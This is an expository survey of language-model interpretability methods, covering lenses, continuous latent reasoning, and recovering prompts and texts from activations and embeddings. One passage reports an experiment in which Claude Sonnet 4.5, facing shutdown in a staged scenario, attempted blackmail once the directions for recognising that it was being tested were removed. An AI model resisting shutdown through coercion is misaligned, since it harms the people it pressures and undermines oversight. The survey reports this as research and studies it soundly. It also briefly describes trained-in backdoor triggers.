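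For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a divergence of 3.7. GPT-4's guess, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", had a divergence of 19.4. With natural logarithms and a response of 100 tokens, 3.7 means each token is about 4% less likely than under the original prompt, and 19.4 means about 18%. The optimised prompts had a lower divergence than GPT-4's guesses for 92 of the 100 prompts tested.

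Readable equivalents are still possible. The original prompt is one, and it almost always did best. GPT-4 was guessing from the responses, without hundreds of attempts to improve its score. Searches limited to common English tokens did at least as well as unrestricted ones, so the strange fragments aren't essential, although a penalty on unnatural text usually made the match worse. The fragments do matter within any one twin, since Melamed and colleagues found that replacing random tokens did more harm to the twins than to ordinary prompts.

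The twins also work on models that were not used in the search. GPT-4 gave its top rating to Gemini Pro's responses for 75 of the 100 twins, compared with 71 for Vicuna-7B, the model used to find them, and 36 for Claude 3 Haiku. This may be partly because many twins contain recognisable words. A model that ignored everything in the soil prompt except "aerate soil" and "ways" could still give a good answer.

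A twin can reproduce a prompt's responses without producing the activations that a researcher wanted to explain. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) cites work by Rakotonirina and colleagues, who traced machine-made prompts and comparable natural text through the layers of a language model and found that their activations often follow different paths.

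## Reading activations through the output vocabulary

Nearest-token projection compares a vector with the token embeddings at a language model's input. The model's final step turns the last layer's activation into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. In 2020 a blogger writing as nostalgebraist applied this step to activations from the middle layers of GPT-2, and the highest-scoring tokens often made sense. This method, called the logit lens, produces a ranked list of tokens rather than an input that would produce the activation.

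### Applying the last step early

The output matrix W has one row for each token. Multiplying a row by the activation h gives the token's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p = softmax(W·h)

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens: "red" with the row (1, 0), "blue" with (0, 1) and "purple" with (1, 1). The activation h = (2, 1) gives them scores of 2, 1 and 3. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 20.09, then divides each result by their total, 30.19. The probabilities are about 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. Real models also rescale h before computing the scores.

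If (2, 1) comes from the last layer, these are the model's real predictions for the next token. If it comes from a middle layer, they are what the model would predict if the remaining layers did nothing. The logit lens therefore assumes that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one. This is plausible because each layer only adds to the vectors it receives, but it isn't guaranteed. Suppose the remaining layers rotate every vector 90 degrees clockwise, so that (a, b) becomes (b, −a). Then (2, 1) becomes (1, −2), the scores are 1, −2 and −1, and the model predicts "red" with a probability of 0.84. The logit lens gives "purple", even though the middle activation contained everything the model needed to predict "red".

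Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even when it seems to work, the way a model represents a feature may drift from layer to layer. Their tuned lens leaves the model unchanged and learns a correction for each layer, consisting of a matrix A and a vector b:

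p = softmax(W·(A·h + b))

Training adjusts A and b until these probabilities are as close as possible to the model's final ones. In the example, the best A is the quarter turn and the best b is zero.

However, setting A to zero and b to (1, −2) would also give "red" a probability of 0.84, whatever the activation. If "red" were a common next word in the training text, this lens would predict quite well without using the activation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the model's layers, A left the activation almost unchanged, and nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from b, which is the same for every input.

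In later layers, the tuned lens tends to skip intermediate steps and show the final answer. For one prompt, the model had to get from an unstated planet, Mars, to the answer "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the layers, while the logit lens showed "Mars" before "red" in the upper layers. Like other probes, a tuned lens can rely on loosely related cues, so its early "red" doesn't mean the model had already reached the answer.

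### Directions tied to words

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic and studied the company's own Claude models, wanted to find what an activation makes a model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text. They nudge the activation at position t and calculate how much the last layer's activations move at that position and every later one. The table of these slopes is called a Jacobian. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, averages it over positions and 1,000 texts:

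J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t, for all t′ ≥ t

p = softmax(W·J·h)

If J left every vector unchanged, the J-lens would be the same as the logit lens. In the colour example, J is the quarter turn, and the J-lens finds that turn without being trained to match the model's predictions.

Averaging across texts separates a direction's general effect on the model's output from its effect in one context. Suppose a small push along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 4, 0, 1 and 3 in four texts. It raises the score of "eight" by 5 in the first text, which is a question about legs, and by 0 in the others. On average, the push raises "spider" by 2 and "eight" by 1.25, so the direction has more to do with "spider", although the first text alone would suggest "eight".

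The meaning of a J-lens readout depends on the layer it comes from. Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Those from the middle layers often name something that the model is neither reading nor about to write, and those from the last few layers predict the next token. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the top token was "orange" over a range of layers, then became "edly", the rest of the word, in the last few.

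To compare the three lenses, Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts whose answers required a known but unstated intermediate step. The J-lens recovered these steps best on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. But it was the worst of the three at predicting the next token for most of the network, so accuracy on that task is a poor guide to how well a lens reveals intermediate steps.

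### Swapping one word for another

To test whether the model uses what a readout shows, Gurnee and colleagues exchange the amounts of two words in the activation and leave the rest alone:

h′ = h + V·(σ(c) − c)

V holds the two words' J-lens directions, c is the amount of each direction in the activation, and σ swaps the two amounts. If the directions were the first two axes, the activation (5, 1, 7) would become (1, 5, 7).

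When a model reads the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the readout from the middle layers, even though it isn't in the prompt. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the activations changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new word 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

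Swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the swap didn't merely exchange one answer for another, as it might have if the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8". The swap may also create an activation that no prompt produces, as with steering vectors. Damage from such an activation could explain a wrong answer, but it would rarely give exactly 6, the number of legs on an ant.

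The swaps often fail. When the researchers exchanged countries, months, animals or number words in prompts asking for facts about them, 76 of 192 swaps put the expected answer first. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Most failures involved words that were only weakly present in the original activation, especially numbers.

A word can also appear in the readout when the model's output doesn't depend on it. "Spanish" appeared at similar rates whether Sonnet 4.5 had to name the language of a Spanish passage, name a famous author in that language, or continue the passage. Swapping it for "French" changed the named language to French and the author from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

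Information can also affect the output without appearing in the readout. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right column, but no numbers appeared among the top readouts. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap had no effect on where the model broke lines.

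### What the words leave out

The J-lens has more directions than an activation has numbers, so some weighted sum of them can reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the sum to a small number of directions, usually no more than 25, with only positive weights. They call the set of vectors they can build this way the J-space. The part of an activation inside the J-space accounts for at most 10% of its variance beyond what the same number of random directions would explain.

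To find out what the rest does, they derived directions for concepts without using the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts about each concept and subtracting the average for other concepts. They then split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and used each part for swaps:

| Test | J-lens directions | Part inside the J-space | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item the model was told to think of (new item among the top five outputs) | 88% | 59% | 5% |
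| Two-step questions (new answer comes first) | 60% | 61% | 28% |

The parts inside the J-space made up only about 6 to 7% of the variance in the first test and 10 to 15% in the second. The remainder's effect on the two-step questions fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space amounts at their original values. This suggests that the remainder worked mostly by changing the J-space in later layers.

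When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest of these directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write, Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and extract answers from a passage. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero when they removed the directions over a wide range of layers.

Another experiment removed a single theme. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 was given information that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readouts, and the model's written reasoning described the scenario as a test in 71% of runs. Removing the directions for a list of such words reduced this to 3%. The model then attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before the removal. These directions therefore helped prevent blackmail,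 but they weren't the only reason the model refrained, since it still refrained in most runs without them.

Each J-lens direction stands for one token, so "blackmail" shows up only as "black". A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the words are related, and some lists make no sense to the researchers. Methods that describe an activation in full sentences can express these relations, but they carry a greater risk of confabulation. Gurnee and colleagues also tried to find directions for longer words by averaging the activations just before each word appeared. This recovered "blackmail", but the resulting lens sometimes skipped intermediate steps and showed the answer, as the tuned lens does.

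### When the reasoning stays in vectors

Removing J-lens directions harmed the model's performance on mathematics problems less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't have to hold steps in its activations when it writes them down. Some experimental models instead replace written steps with activations. The best-known method for training them is Coconut, introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024).

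Normally a model picks one token and feeds its embedding back as the next input. In the colour example, it would probably write "purple", and the next step would receive only that word's embedding. Coconut instead feeds back the last layer's activation, (2, 1), which keeps the weaker support for "red". *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that such a vector, called a continuous thought, can in principle hold several possible next steps at once. Coconut's developers compare this to a breadth-first search, which explores many paths in parallel.

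Training starts with written reasoning and replaces it with continuous thoughts one step at a time. Hao and colleagues point out that this trains a thought to help the model predict the reasoning that follows, not to compress the step it replaces. A thought could therefore be useful without resembling any written step.

Continuous thoughts come from the last layer, so they are already in the coordinate system the logit lens uses. But the top token is only the one the model would have ranked highest if it had been generating text at that point. The model instead passes the whole vector to the next step, which may use parts of it that the top token doesn't reflect.

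*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) found that continuous thoughts had similar geometry to the matching written steps, and that a linear map could recover the steps from the thoughts. The paper concludes that the thoughts are "faithful, compressed encodings of the reasoning process". Neither result shows whether the answer depends on the steps.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, first tested whether models need their continuous thoughts. They trained GPT-2 Small and a one-billion-parameter Llama model with Coconut and a related method, CODI, giving each model six thoughts per problem. They then made the models answer before completing all six. On two sets of logic puzzles, the answers almost never changed, even with no thoughts. By comparison, models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47 to 98% of their steps.

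On the harder set of puzzles, the GPT-2 model trained with Coconut was right 98% of the time, compared with 76% for one trained to answer immediately. To see whether the thoughts caused this gain, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained further models to answer in three ways: immediately, after written steps, or after continuous thoughts. The Coconut versions did equally well on the puzzles with and without thoughts, so the gain probably came from training on worked solutions. This is evidence that Coconut doesn't solve these puzzles by searching through its thoughts, though it might search in some way while reading the prompt.

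On arithmetic word problems, the ordinary models did change their answers when the thoughts were cut short, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked in those thoughts for the steps of correct solutions. One problem was to find how long Carmen spends on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. In the GPT-2 model trained with Coconut, the top ten tokens for one thought included 3 and 10, and the top token for the next was 30. Later thoughts gave 5 and 8, then 40, and finally 70, the correct answer.

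A solution counted as found if every step's result appeared among the top ten tokens at some position and the numbers used to compute it appeared at earlier positions. For this model, 65% of correctly answered problems had a valid solution, or 93% if the inputs to a step could also come from the question. For the other three models, the figures were 8 to 17% and 65 to 71%, because their thoughts mostly contained results but not the numbers that produced them. When the models answered incorrectly, a valid solution still appeared 24 to 36% of the time.

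As a control, they searched for solutions to five other problems of the same length, and found at least one only 2 to 8% of the time. This shows that such long lists don't contain just any calculation. The control is a weaker test of whether the thoughts contain the right steps, because the other problems involve different numbers. Searching for wrong calculations that use the question's own numbers would have been a stricter test.

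Dilgren and Wiegreffe also looked for steps without knowing the solution, and checked each candidate by changing a number in the question. For example, if Carmen solves 4 crosswords instead of 3, the 30 in the readout should become 40. For the GPT-2 model trained with Coconut, they confirmed a complete chain of steps in 67% of correctly answered problems when all three changes per step had to change the readout as expected, and in 93% when one was enough. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for incorrectly answered problems.

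This shows that the readout follows the calculation, but changing the question could affect the readout and the answer separately. Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that the model uses the steps they found. Activation patching would test this more directly. A researcher could keep the original question, replace the thought that decodes to 30 with the thought from the altered problem that decodes to 40, and see whether the answer changes from 70 to 80.

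Their three-way models give another reason for caution. Even on arithmetic, the Coconut versions were about as accurate without continuous thoughts as with them. Without the thoughts, GPT-2 was 0.3 percentage points more accurate and Llama was 0.9 points less accurate. A model may rely on continuous thoughts because of how it was trained, even if it could have learned to do just as well without them.

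Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions, which may be why the vectors they reason in are so readable. Dilgren and Wiegreffe expect that the logit lens may work less well on models that learn to reason in vectors during their initial training, with less influence from written language.

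## Recovering the prompt from a language model's activations

The logit lens and similar methods list words that an activation makes a model more likely to write. Other methods look for the prompt that produced the activation. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a whole transformer almost never gives two different prompts the same activation, even though several of its steps discard information when taken alone. For example, one common form of normalisation subtracts a vector's average from each of its numbers, so (1, 3) and (2, 4) both become (−1, 1).

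### Why two prompts almost never share an activation

The theorem covers models that write from left to right, and concerns the last layer's activation at the last token of the prompt. If training starts from random weights and runs for a finite number of steps, then with probability 1

r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ) whenever s ≠ s′

Here r(s; θ) is the activation for prompt s, and θ stands for all the model's weights. Prompts can have any length up to the model's limit. A function is injective if it never gives two different inputs the same output.

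For example, if the encoder that adds two numbers first multiplies each by its own weight, the code for (a, b) is θ₁a + θ₂b. With both weights equal to 1, (4, 1) and (2, 3) have the same code, 5. In general, they share a code only if 4θ₁ + θ₂ = 2θ₁ + 3θ₂, which simplifies to θ₁ = θ₂. On a plane with one axis for each weight, these solutions form a line, which has no area, so weights drawn at random from a continuous range have probability 0 of landing on it. With weights of 1.03 and 0.98, the six pairs that used to share the code 5 have codes of 4.90, 4.95, 5.00, 5.05, 5.10 and 5.15.

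The proof for transformers first shows that the activation is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every setting of the weights. Sums, products, exponentials and the smooth functions inside most MLPs are real-analytic, and so are their compositions. The squared distance between two prompts' activations is therefore real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero for every setting of the weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like the line in the example.

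To rule out the first possibility, Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting that separates the two prompts. If the prompts end in different tokens, the setting switches off the layers, so the last activation is just an embedding plus a position vector. If the prompts differ only earlier, the setting makes an attention head copy information from the first position where they differ. Because the vocabulary is finite and prompt length is limited, there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the settings that make any pair collide still take up no volume in total.

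The proof must also rule out collisions created by training. Each training step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the error and η the step size. This could create collisions if it squeezed a region of weights into a set with no volume. For a single weight and an error of θ²/2, a step size of 0.5 halves the weight, so different starting values stay different, but a step size of 1 sends every starting value to 0. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that step sizes between 0 and 1 never cause such a collapse in a transformer, whatever the training examples.

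Collisions are still possible in a model built by hand. If two tokens have the same embedding, for example, swapping them doesn't change the activations. The proof also doesn't cover quantisation or functions with sharp corners. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to every layer but points out that it treats weights as exact real numbers, while computers store them with limited precision. The analysis also doesn't cover common training practices such as clipping large gradients.

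### How far apart the activations are

Nikolaou and colleagues therefore looked for collisions in real models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web pages, the Pile and Python code and compared the last-token activations of about 5 billion pairs. No pair came within their threshold of 10⁻⁶ in any layer of the six models they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.129 apart in the middle one. For the last layer, the paper gives 0.620 in one place and 1.274 in another. The closest pairs they examined were mostly snippets of code that differed only in the number of line breaks at the end.

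They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations and added every possible next token to each. They compared more than 343 billion of the resulting pairs per model and again found no collision. But a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ prompts of ten tokens, so no test can cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

Finding no collisions is also less surprising than it sounds. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that a model is invertible over a finite set of inputs if each input has a different output. This is almost guaranteed when each output vector contains so many numbers, so all language models are invertible in this limited sense. The distance between activations is more informative. In the example, the codes from 4.90 to 5.15 are all different, but they all become 5 when rounded to whole numbers.

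Von Strauss worked out when such rounding is safe. If each activation has d numbers and the closest two activations are a distance m apart, rounding to multiples of δ can't cause a collision as long as

δ < m / √d

If activations have 4,096 numbers and the closest pair is 0.64 apart, δ has to be below 0.01. In tests on Llama-3 and Qwen models, storing activations in 8 bits caused no collisions, but storing them in 4 bits caused a few, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had found none with 4 bits, but they quantised the weights rather than the activations. Von Strauss also found that as prompts grew longer, the hardest pairs to separate moved closer together relative to the number of tokens in which they differed.

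### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

Nikolaou and colleagues also introduced SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from one layer's activations. It needs the activation at every position, as well as the model up to that layer.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, a, b and c, and the prompt is "a b". The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT runs the model on a, b and c and finds that only a gives the right activation. It then compares the second activation with those for "a a", "a b" and "a c", and only "a b" matches. This takes at most six tries, compared with nine possible two-token prompts. A 20-token prompt would take at most 60 tries, compared with about 3.5 billion possible prompts.

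A real vocabulary is much larger, so the order in which SIPIT tries tokens matters. It treats the unknown token as a continuous vector, adjusts that vector to reduce the mismatch between the activations, and first tries the tokens whose embeddings are closest to it. For each one, it runs the model and accepts the token if the resulting activations match the observed ones within a small tolerance. SIPIT can therefore handle noise in the activations, as long as the noise is smaller than half the distance between the activations of the two closest candidates.

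Nikolaou and colleagues tested SIPIT on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens. It recovered every token and took an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also recovered every token but took more than an hour. A version of PEZ, the search for text prompts described earlier, recovered none. On Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, SIPIT recovered all 50 prompts of 10 tokens and tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary on average.

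Unlike a trained inverter, SIPIT works without assumptions about what a prompt looks like. Nikolaou and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 with 100-token prompts. It recovered random sequences as accurately as ordinary sentences, and somewhat faster, so a successful recovery can't come from guessing likely text.

Słowikowski and Majewski also used the last-layer activations at every position, but their search finishes moving the continuous vector before it tries any real tokens. It then tests the nearest tokens in order, up to a set limit. They compared two settings with SIPIT on the same 100 prompts of ten tokens:

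| Method | Prompts recovered exactly | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 steps, then up to 2,000 tokens | 73% | 17.8 |
| Up to 2,000 steps, then up to 10,000 tokens | 96% | 30.6 |
| SIPIT | 100% | 0.65 |

In larger samples, the two settings of the researchers' own method recovered 66.9% and 97.5% of prompts. Most failures involved common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. The embeddings of these tokens lie in a crowded region, so a small error in the vector can rank many other tokens above the right one. Names, numbers and technical terms have fewer close neighbours, and the method recovered them almost perfectly. A wrong token also made every later token harder to recover, because the search then continued from incorrect text.

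These results matter for privacy. Some systems run a model's first layers on a user's device and send only the activations to a server, on the assumption that nobody can read them. Both groups of researchers conclude that stored or transmitted activations need the same protection as the text itself.

### Working from the last activation alone

According to the theorem, the last token's activation is enough to identify the whole prompt. But SIPIT can't recover the prompt from that activation alone, because it couldn't check the first token before moving on to the second. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for this case to future work.

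In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the prompt from its last token's activation. A small network, the adapter, turns that activation into several vectors that a second language model can take as input, and the second model writes out the text. They trained the adapter on 640,000 Wikipedia passages and left the second model unchanged.

For passages of 16 tokens, the method recovered roughly half of the words. Its word-overlap score, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.45 to 0.64 depending on the models. Longer passages were harder to recover. With Llama-3.1-8B, the score fell from about 0.60 for 8 tokens to 0.36 for 64, although the reconstructions usually kept the topic.

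As a control, the researchers trained the adapter on activations paired with unrelated passages. The results were much worse, so the normal reconstructions depend on the activation and not just on the second model's knowledge of ordinary text. The second model can still use that knowledge to fill gaps. A passage about films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards was reconstructed as one about the 80th, and its 18 films became 14. If the theorem holds for this model, the activation determines the right numbers, but the inverter failed to extract them and produced plausible ones instead. A round-trip check could expose such an error.

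Li and colleagues use trained inverters as a control for verbalizers. They first recover a prompt from the activations, then have a language model answer questions from the recovered text. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) needs even less access. It uses only the text of a model's response and can return several prompts that might have led to it.

### Returning many inputs with similar activations

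An exact prompt doesn't show which of its features have much effect on the activation. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, therefore look for all the inputs whose activations are close to a given one, and ask what those inputs have in common. For an activation z, they collect inputs x that satisfy

D(f(x), z) ≤ ε

where f(x) is the activation for x, D is a measure of distance, and ε is a threshold that the researcher chooses. They train a decoder to turn activations into inputs, then add noise and randomness so that it produces a wide range of candidates. Each candidate goes back through the original model, which shows whether it is within the threshold. This round-trip check guarantees that the accepted inputs belong in the set, but the decoder could still miss some kinds of input. Readers would then overestimate how much information the activation contains.

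Their clearest example is a small transformer that counts letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should output 8, the number of times v appears before the bar. It was right 99.5% of the time on test data. For an input with three g's before the bar, Huang and colleagues inverted the activation at the letter after the bar. Before the first layer's MLP, the inputs with close activations all had g as the letter to count, but some contained three g's and others four. After the MLP, only inputs with three were close. At the colon in the next layer, the count was still three, but the letter could be c or m instead of g. The letter is no longer necessary at that point because the model only has to output the count.

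The reading depends on the threshold ε. In the weighted-sum example, suppose the code for (2, 3) is 5.00. With ε = 0.2, all six pairs that sum to 5 fit, and they have only their sum in common. With ε = 0.01, only (2, 3) fits. If the next stage rounds the code to a whole number, the wider threshold better describes what that stage can use.

Huang and colleagues argue that later parts of a network can use large differences between activations more easily than small ones. They tried several thresholds and chose values that gave coherent readings, so the result depends partly on their judgement. Small differences can also matter. In the counting model, inputs with three and four occurrences of g had similar activations before the MLP, but the MLP moved those activations far apart. Treating the two counts as interchangeable before the MLP would have missed information that the MLP used.

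InverseScope, a related method by Luo and colleagues, examines the range of inputs that fit an activation for features relevant to a particular task.

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, train a copy of a language model to write texts that match a given direction v. Training rewards each text x for its best match at any position t:

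score = max over t of cos(v, h_t(x))

Here h_t(x) is the original model's activation at position t. On Qwen3.6-27B activations held out from training, the method reached a cosine similarity of 0.80 with one generated text and 0.87 with the best of 64, after subtracting the average activation. Searching 10 million tokens of existing text gave 0.60. Anyone can check a generated text by running the original model on it. However, the generated texts are less varied than those found by search, so they may show only some of the kinds of text that activate a direction.

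The method again did poorly with exact numbers. The researchers trained small changes into the model that made it write certain phrases after a trigger. They then gave their method the direction that each change responds to, trying both signs of the direction and counting the one that gave better results. When the trigger was a word such as "Norway", 69% of the resulting texts named it, but none did when it was a three-digit code.

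### What an exact prompt leaves unexplained

SIPIT returns the same text from every layer. For the question about the animal that spins webs, an exact recovery would give the question itself from the first layer and from the middle layers, where the J-lens finds "spider". The recovered text wouldn't contain "spider" or any other sign of what the model had worked out. SIPIT identifies the prompt by running the model on different candidates, so it can recover the prompt without revealing what the model does with it.

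Injectivity doesn't depend on what a model has learned, since the theorem holds for random weights before any training. Von Strauss trained a small GPT-2 from scratch and measured how well its activations separated different prompts, after correcting for their overall size. The separation fluctuated during training but didn't steadily rise or fall. A good reconstruction is possible even if a network has learned nothing useful, as He and colleagues showed by recovering photographs from an image network with random weights.

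Nikolaou and colleagues argue that when a probe or an inversion method fails, the information is still present in the activations. This helps in interpreting failures, at least where their assumptions hold, but it also makes successes less informative. If an activation determines the whole prompt, it also determines everything that can be calculated from the prompt, including details that later layers may never use, such as whether the number of vowels is even.

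In one of their own tests, they put 10,000 different openings in front of the unfinished sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word was always "dog", but no two activations were the same, and in Mistral-7B's last layer the closest two were about 3.5 apart. The activations therefore identify the openings, even though the openings don't affect the model's choice of the next word. They could still affect what the model writes later.

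Huang and colleagues used activation patching to test which activations the counting model relies on. They replaced its attention outputs with those from an input with one letter before the bar changed. Replacing the output at either the colon or the letter after the bar was enough to produce the whole change in the model's prediction. Once they had replaced the output at the letter, replacing the one at the colon had almost no further effect. This supports the explanation they had formed from the inverted activations, that the model counts at the letter and then copies the result to the colon.

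## Turning an edited text embedding back into a sentence

SIPIT and the other methods for recovering prompts start from activations that a model computed from real text. Avitan and colleagues instead inverted embeddings that they had edited. Researchers can change a concept such as gender in a vector by using directions calculated from labelled examples, but the calculation doesn't show what else in the text would change. To find out, they encoded short biographies, changed the gender information in each embedding and turned the result back into text. The new text is called a string counterfactual, and it's the written equivalent of a counterfactual image. (Natural language autoencoders, covered later, allow the reverse: editing a description to alter an activation.)

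### Editing gender in a vector

The biographies come from BiasInBios, a collection of web biographies labeled with each person's gender and profession. The encoder, GTR-base, is a model for searching documents. It computes an activation for every token and averages the activations into one vector for the whole text.

Avitan and colleagues compared three edits. LEACE removes gender by replacing each vector h with P·h + b. It chooses the matrix P and the vector b to move the vectors as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can predict gender better than by always guessing the more common one. MiMiC changes one gender to the other by shifting and stretching the vectors of men's biographies until their average and their spread in every direction match those of women's biographies, or the reverse. MiMiC+ does the same, then moves the vectors further along the line between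 the two averages.

Suppose gender were a single number that averages −1 in men's biographies, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 1 in women's, with a standard deviation of 1. One man's biography has a value of −0.5, one standard deviation above the men's average. With equal numbers of men and women, LEACE would change everyone's value to 0. MiMiC would change this man's to 2, one standard deviation above the women's average. MiMiC+, at the strength used in the experiments, adds twice the distance between the averages to that, giving 6. This is five standard deviations above the women's average, so MiMiC+ can easily produce an off-distribution vector.

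### Guessing, encoding and correcting

To get from the edited vector to a text, they trained an inverter of the kind introduced by Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. A small network converts the embedding e into 16 vectors that a language model can take as input, and the language model writes a first guess, x₀. The encoder then embeds this guess. A second language model, the corrector, receives both embeddings, the difference between them and the guess itself, and writes a better guess:

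êₖ = enc(xₖ)

xₖ₊₁ = corrector(e, êₖ, e − êₖ, xₖ)

This repeats for up to 50 rounds. The most accurate version keeps several guesses, produces several corrections of each, and continues with those whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to e. The method therefore runs a round-trip check in every round. It needs to run the encoder but doesn't need its weights or gradients.

Morris and colleagues give an example with a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen:

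| Guess | Date of birth | Birthplace | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | 0.85 |
| Second | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | 0.99 |
| Third | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | 0.99 |
| Fourth | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | 1.00 |

The third guess was missing only a comma. The second had the wrong day and town, but its similarity was already 0.99, so a high similarity is not good evidence that names and numbers are right.

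For Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens, the first guess was never exactly right. After 50 rounds, the method recovered 41% of the passages exactly, or 92% when it kept several guesses. In a separate comparison, a corrector recovered 52% of passages when it received the embeddings of its guesses and 4% when it didn't. Starting from random tokens gave almost the same accuracy, which suggests that for ordinary embeddings the result depends mainly on the vector rather than on the first guess.

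Longer texts are much harder to recover. For an OpenAI encoder, the best version recovered 61% of texts of up to 32 tokens but only 8% of a set that averaged 81 tokens. Unfamiliar text also lowers accuracy. Morris and colleagues tested 15 search collections and recovered 66% of the questions in the collection with the shortest texts. In a collection of news articles cut to 128 tokens, the reconstructions shared only about half their tokens with the originals. The embeddings of the reconstructions and the originals still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 in every collection.

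Some text can still be recovered from the embeddings of newer encoders. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained the same kind of inverter for GTR-base and two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters from sources it hadn't been trained on. It recovered 47% of health-related instructions from OpenAI's embeddings, 32% from Mistral's and 15% from GTR-base's. For general instructions, it recovered 25%, 19% and 11%. Rates were lowest for short pieces of computer code.

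These rates are lower than the 92% partly because Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction and kept one guess at a time. They trained each inverter once, so the ranking of the encoders may not hold for other methods. Stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may explain why health questions were the easiest. All the prose scored above 87 out of 100 on a measure of similar meaning, including categories where most reconstructions weren't exact. The inverter usually recovers what a text is about, but Elaasar and Lopes didn't separately measure how often it gets names and numbers right.

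### How the edited biographies read

Avitan and colleagues trained their inverter on general text of 64 tokens and then on the biographies themselves. To separate the effect of the edit from the effect of inversion, they also inverted the original embeddings without changing them. This no-edit baseline matters for perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text:

| Biographies | Perplexity for Mistral 7B | Perplexity for GPT-2 |
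|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.6 | 104.7 |
| Reconstructed without an edit | 18.2 | 52.6 |
| LEACE | 18.8 | 53.4 |
| MiMiC | 18.3 | 51.6 |
| MiMiC+ | 19.1 | 48.8 |

Inversion alone halved the perplexity for GPT-2, and the edits then changed it little. The inverter replaces unusual wording with more typical wording, and even the strong push of MiMiC+ produced fluent text. Fluent output is therefore weak evidence that the edited vector resembles the embedding of a real biography.

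Five annotators also judged whether each biography described a man or a woman. These are the percentages for male, female and unclear:

| Edit | Original text | Edited text |
|---|---|---|
| MiMiC, female to male | 3 / 97 / 0 | 82 / 17 / 1 |
| MiMiC, male to female | 90 / 10 / 0 | 9 / 86 / 5 |
| MiMiC+, female to male | 12 / 87 / 1 | 84 / 16 / 0 |
| MiMiC+, male to female | 91 / 9 / 0 | 9 / 88 / 3 |
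| LEACE, originally female | 11 / 85 / 4 | 66 / 26 / 8 |
| LEACE, originally male | 92 / 5 / 3 | 64 / 32 / 4 |

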